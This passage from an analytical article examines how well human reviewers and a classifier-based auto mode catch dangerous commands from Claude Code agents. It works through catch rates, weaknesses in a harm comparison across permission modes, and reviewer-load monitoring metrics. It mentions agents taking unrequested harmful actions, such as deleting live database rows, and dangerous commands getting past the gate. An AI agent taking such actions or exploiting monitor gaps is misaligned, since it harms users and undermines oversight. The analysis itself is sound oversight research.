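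In the running example, where one harmful action a day would cost 10,000 dollars, the extra catches would be worth about 57 dollars a day. Reading 100 requests costs 150 dollars in reviewer time and delay. A reviewer like these testers would cost more than they saved, even if every harmful action the classifier missed was among those 100.

How much the combination catches also depends on who has the final say. Suppose the company sends the person everything the classifier blocks, and an approval lets the action run. The company would then stop only the 137 commands that both refused. Here *s* is 89% and *q* is 14.6%, so the overall catch probability is 13%. A person who can overrule the classifier in this way can reduce false refusals but can't catch anything the classifier missed. Auto mode limits this power for some actions. If it blocks an attempt to send code or passwords outside the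 company, the user can't approve the action within auto mode and has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

Neither calculation describes a reviewer who sees only a few selected requests. The testers saw the dangerous command unmarked among routine prompts. A reviewer who got five requests a day, each with the classifier's reason for flagging it, would have more time for each and would expect more of them to be harmful. They might refuse far more than 14.6%. They might also trust the classifier too much and refuse whatever it flagged without checking. An experiment would need to plant tests in that short queue, with the explanations, and compare the results with the classifier's alone.

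The experiment also leaves out context that only the user has. For example, someone working on a company's plan to move its customers to a new database might know that the move makes a routine clean-up of the old one dangerous today, but a classifier may not have that information. The testers had no projects of their own to protect, so they could hardly have caught problems this way.

For now, the result is better evidence for using the classifier than for removing the person. It doesn't justify relying on the classifier alone, because, as the developer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out, 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

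### Harm in real sessions

An approval gate is meant to reduce harm, but seeded tests and staged experiments measure refusals. Anthropic also looked for harm directly, in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A language model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

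Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags as well as on how many harmful ones occur. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 63 sessions in each mode involved serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or what share of all sessions they were. It also doesn't give sample sizes for the comparison, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

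Users may also have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a guide for Claude Code's users, recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where a mistake is likely to do more damage. If users chose modes for similar reasons in May and June, manual sessions would have contained more serious harm even if the checks were equally good across modes. Differences in session length could bias the comparison in either direction, since more can go wrong in a longer session.

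The rating system could also count a manual session as containing unrequested harm when the user knowingly approved the action. For example, a user may read a request to delete old records, decide it is a good idea and approve it, without having explicitly asked for the deletion beforehand. The sample also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a model's ratings may be wrong in ways that differ between the modes.

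The gap may still be real. It is consistent with the tester experiment, and a classifier that blocks most dangerous commands should prevent some harm. But the comparison is weak evidence of the gap's size, and it provides no evidence of how much a person adds compared with having no gate, because both groups had a gate.

Sessions with permission checks switched off would be a misleading substitute for that missing baseline if users followed Anthropic's advice to switch them off only in isolated containers and virtual machines, where an agent can do less damage. A study could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning sessions to different kinds of approval and checking all of them for harm, not only the flagged ones. But if serious harm occurred in one in 1,000 sessions under one kind of approval and one in 2,000 under another, the study would need about 47,000 sessions in each group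 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite the 13.6% catch rate in the experiment. The advice is reasonable because someone who stops to check one important change knows that it matters and hasn't just approved 50 routine commands. However, Anthropic has published no catch rate for people in that situation.

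### Monitoring a gate in use

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, proposes measures that a company could collect continuously. Under this framework, the company sets a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer at each risk level over a given period. If requests exceed that load, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

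The framework lists six figures to track. They correspond to different parts of the model used here.

| Figure | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Escalation rate | How many requests the screen creates |
| Age of requests in the queue | Whether requests exceed the review budget |
| Approvals per hour | How much time each request can have received |
| Time spent on each request | The smallest possible lapse rate |
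| Override rate | Correct and false refusals combined |
| Detection rate for seeded errors | The reviewer catch rate |

Only the last one shows directly whether reviewers stop harmful actions. The others are easier to collect and can warn of trouble earlier. If approvals per hour double while the time spent on each request halves, the company has reason to run more seeded tests before anything goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly proposes tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less over time and planting known errors, which it calls canaries. It also recommends choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved.

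The framework leaves each organisation to set its own maximum load, but it describes a test that could help. A company has people judge past cases with enough time and resources, then checks how many of the same problems reviewers catch under their normal workload. If careful reviewers identify 80 harmful requests and reviewers under normal load refuse 50 of them, the workload or working conditions account for up to 30 misses. The test can't measure harm that both groups fail to recognise.

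A company could also plant the same kinds of tests in shorter and longer queues to measure how much the catch rate falls as the queue grows. Detecting a fall from 80% to 71%, the limit calculated earlier for Anthropic's two classifier settings, would take about 360 tests at each of two queue lengths. Twenty reviewers who each got one test a day could complete all 720 in 36 working days, but tests that frequent would also make them expect more harm than their real queue contains.
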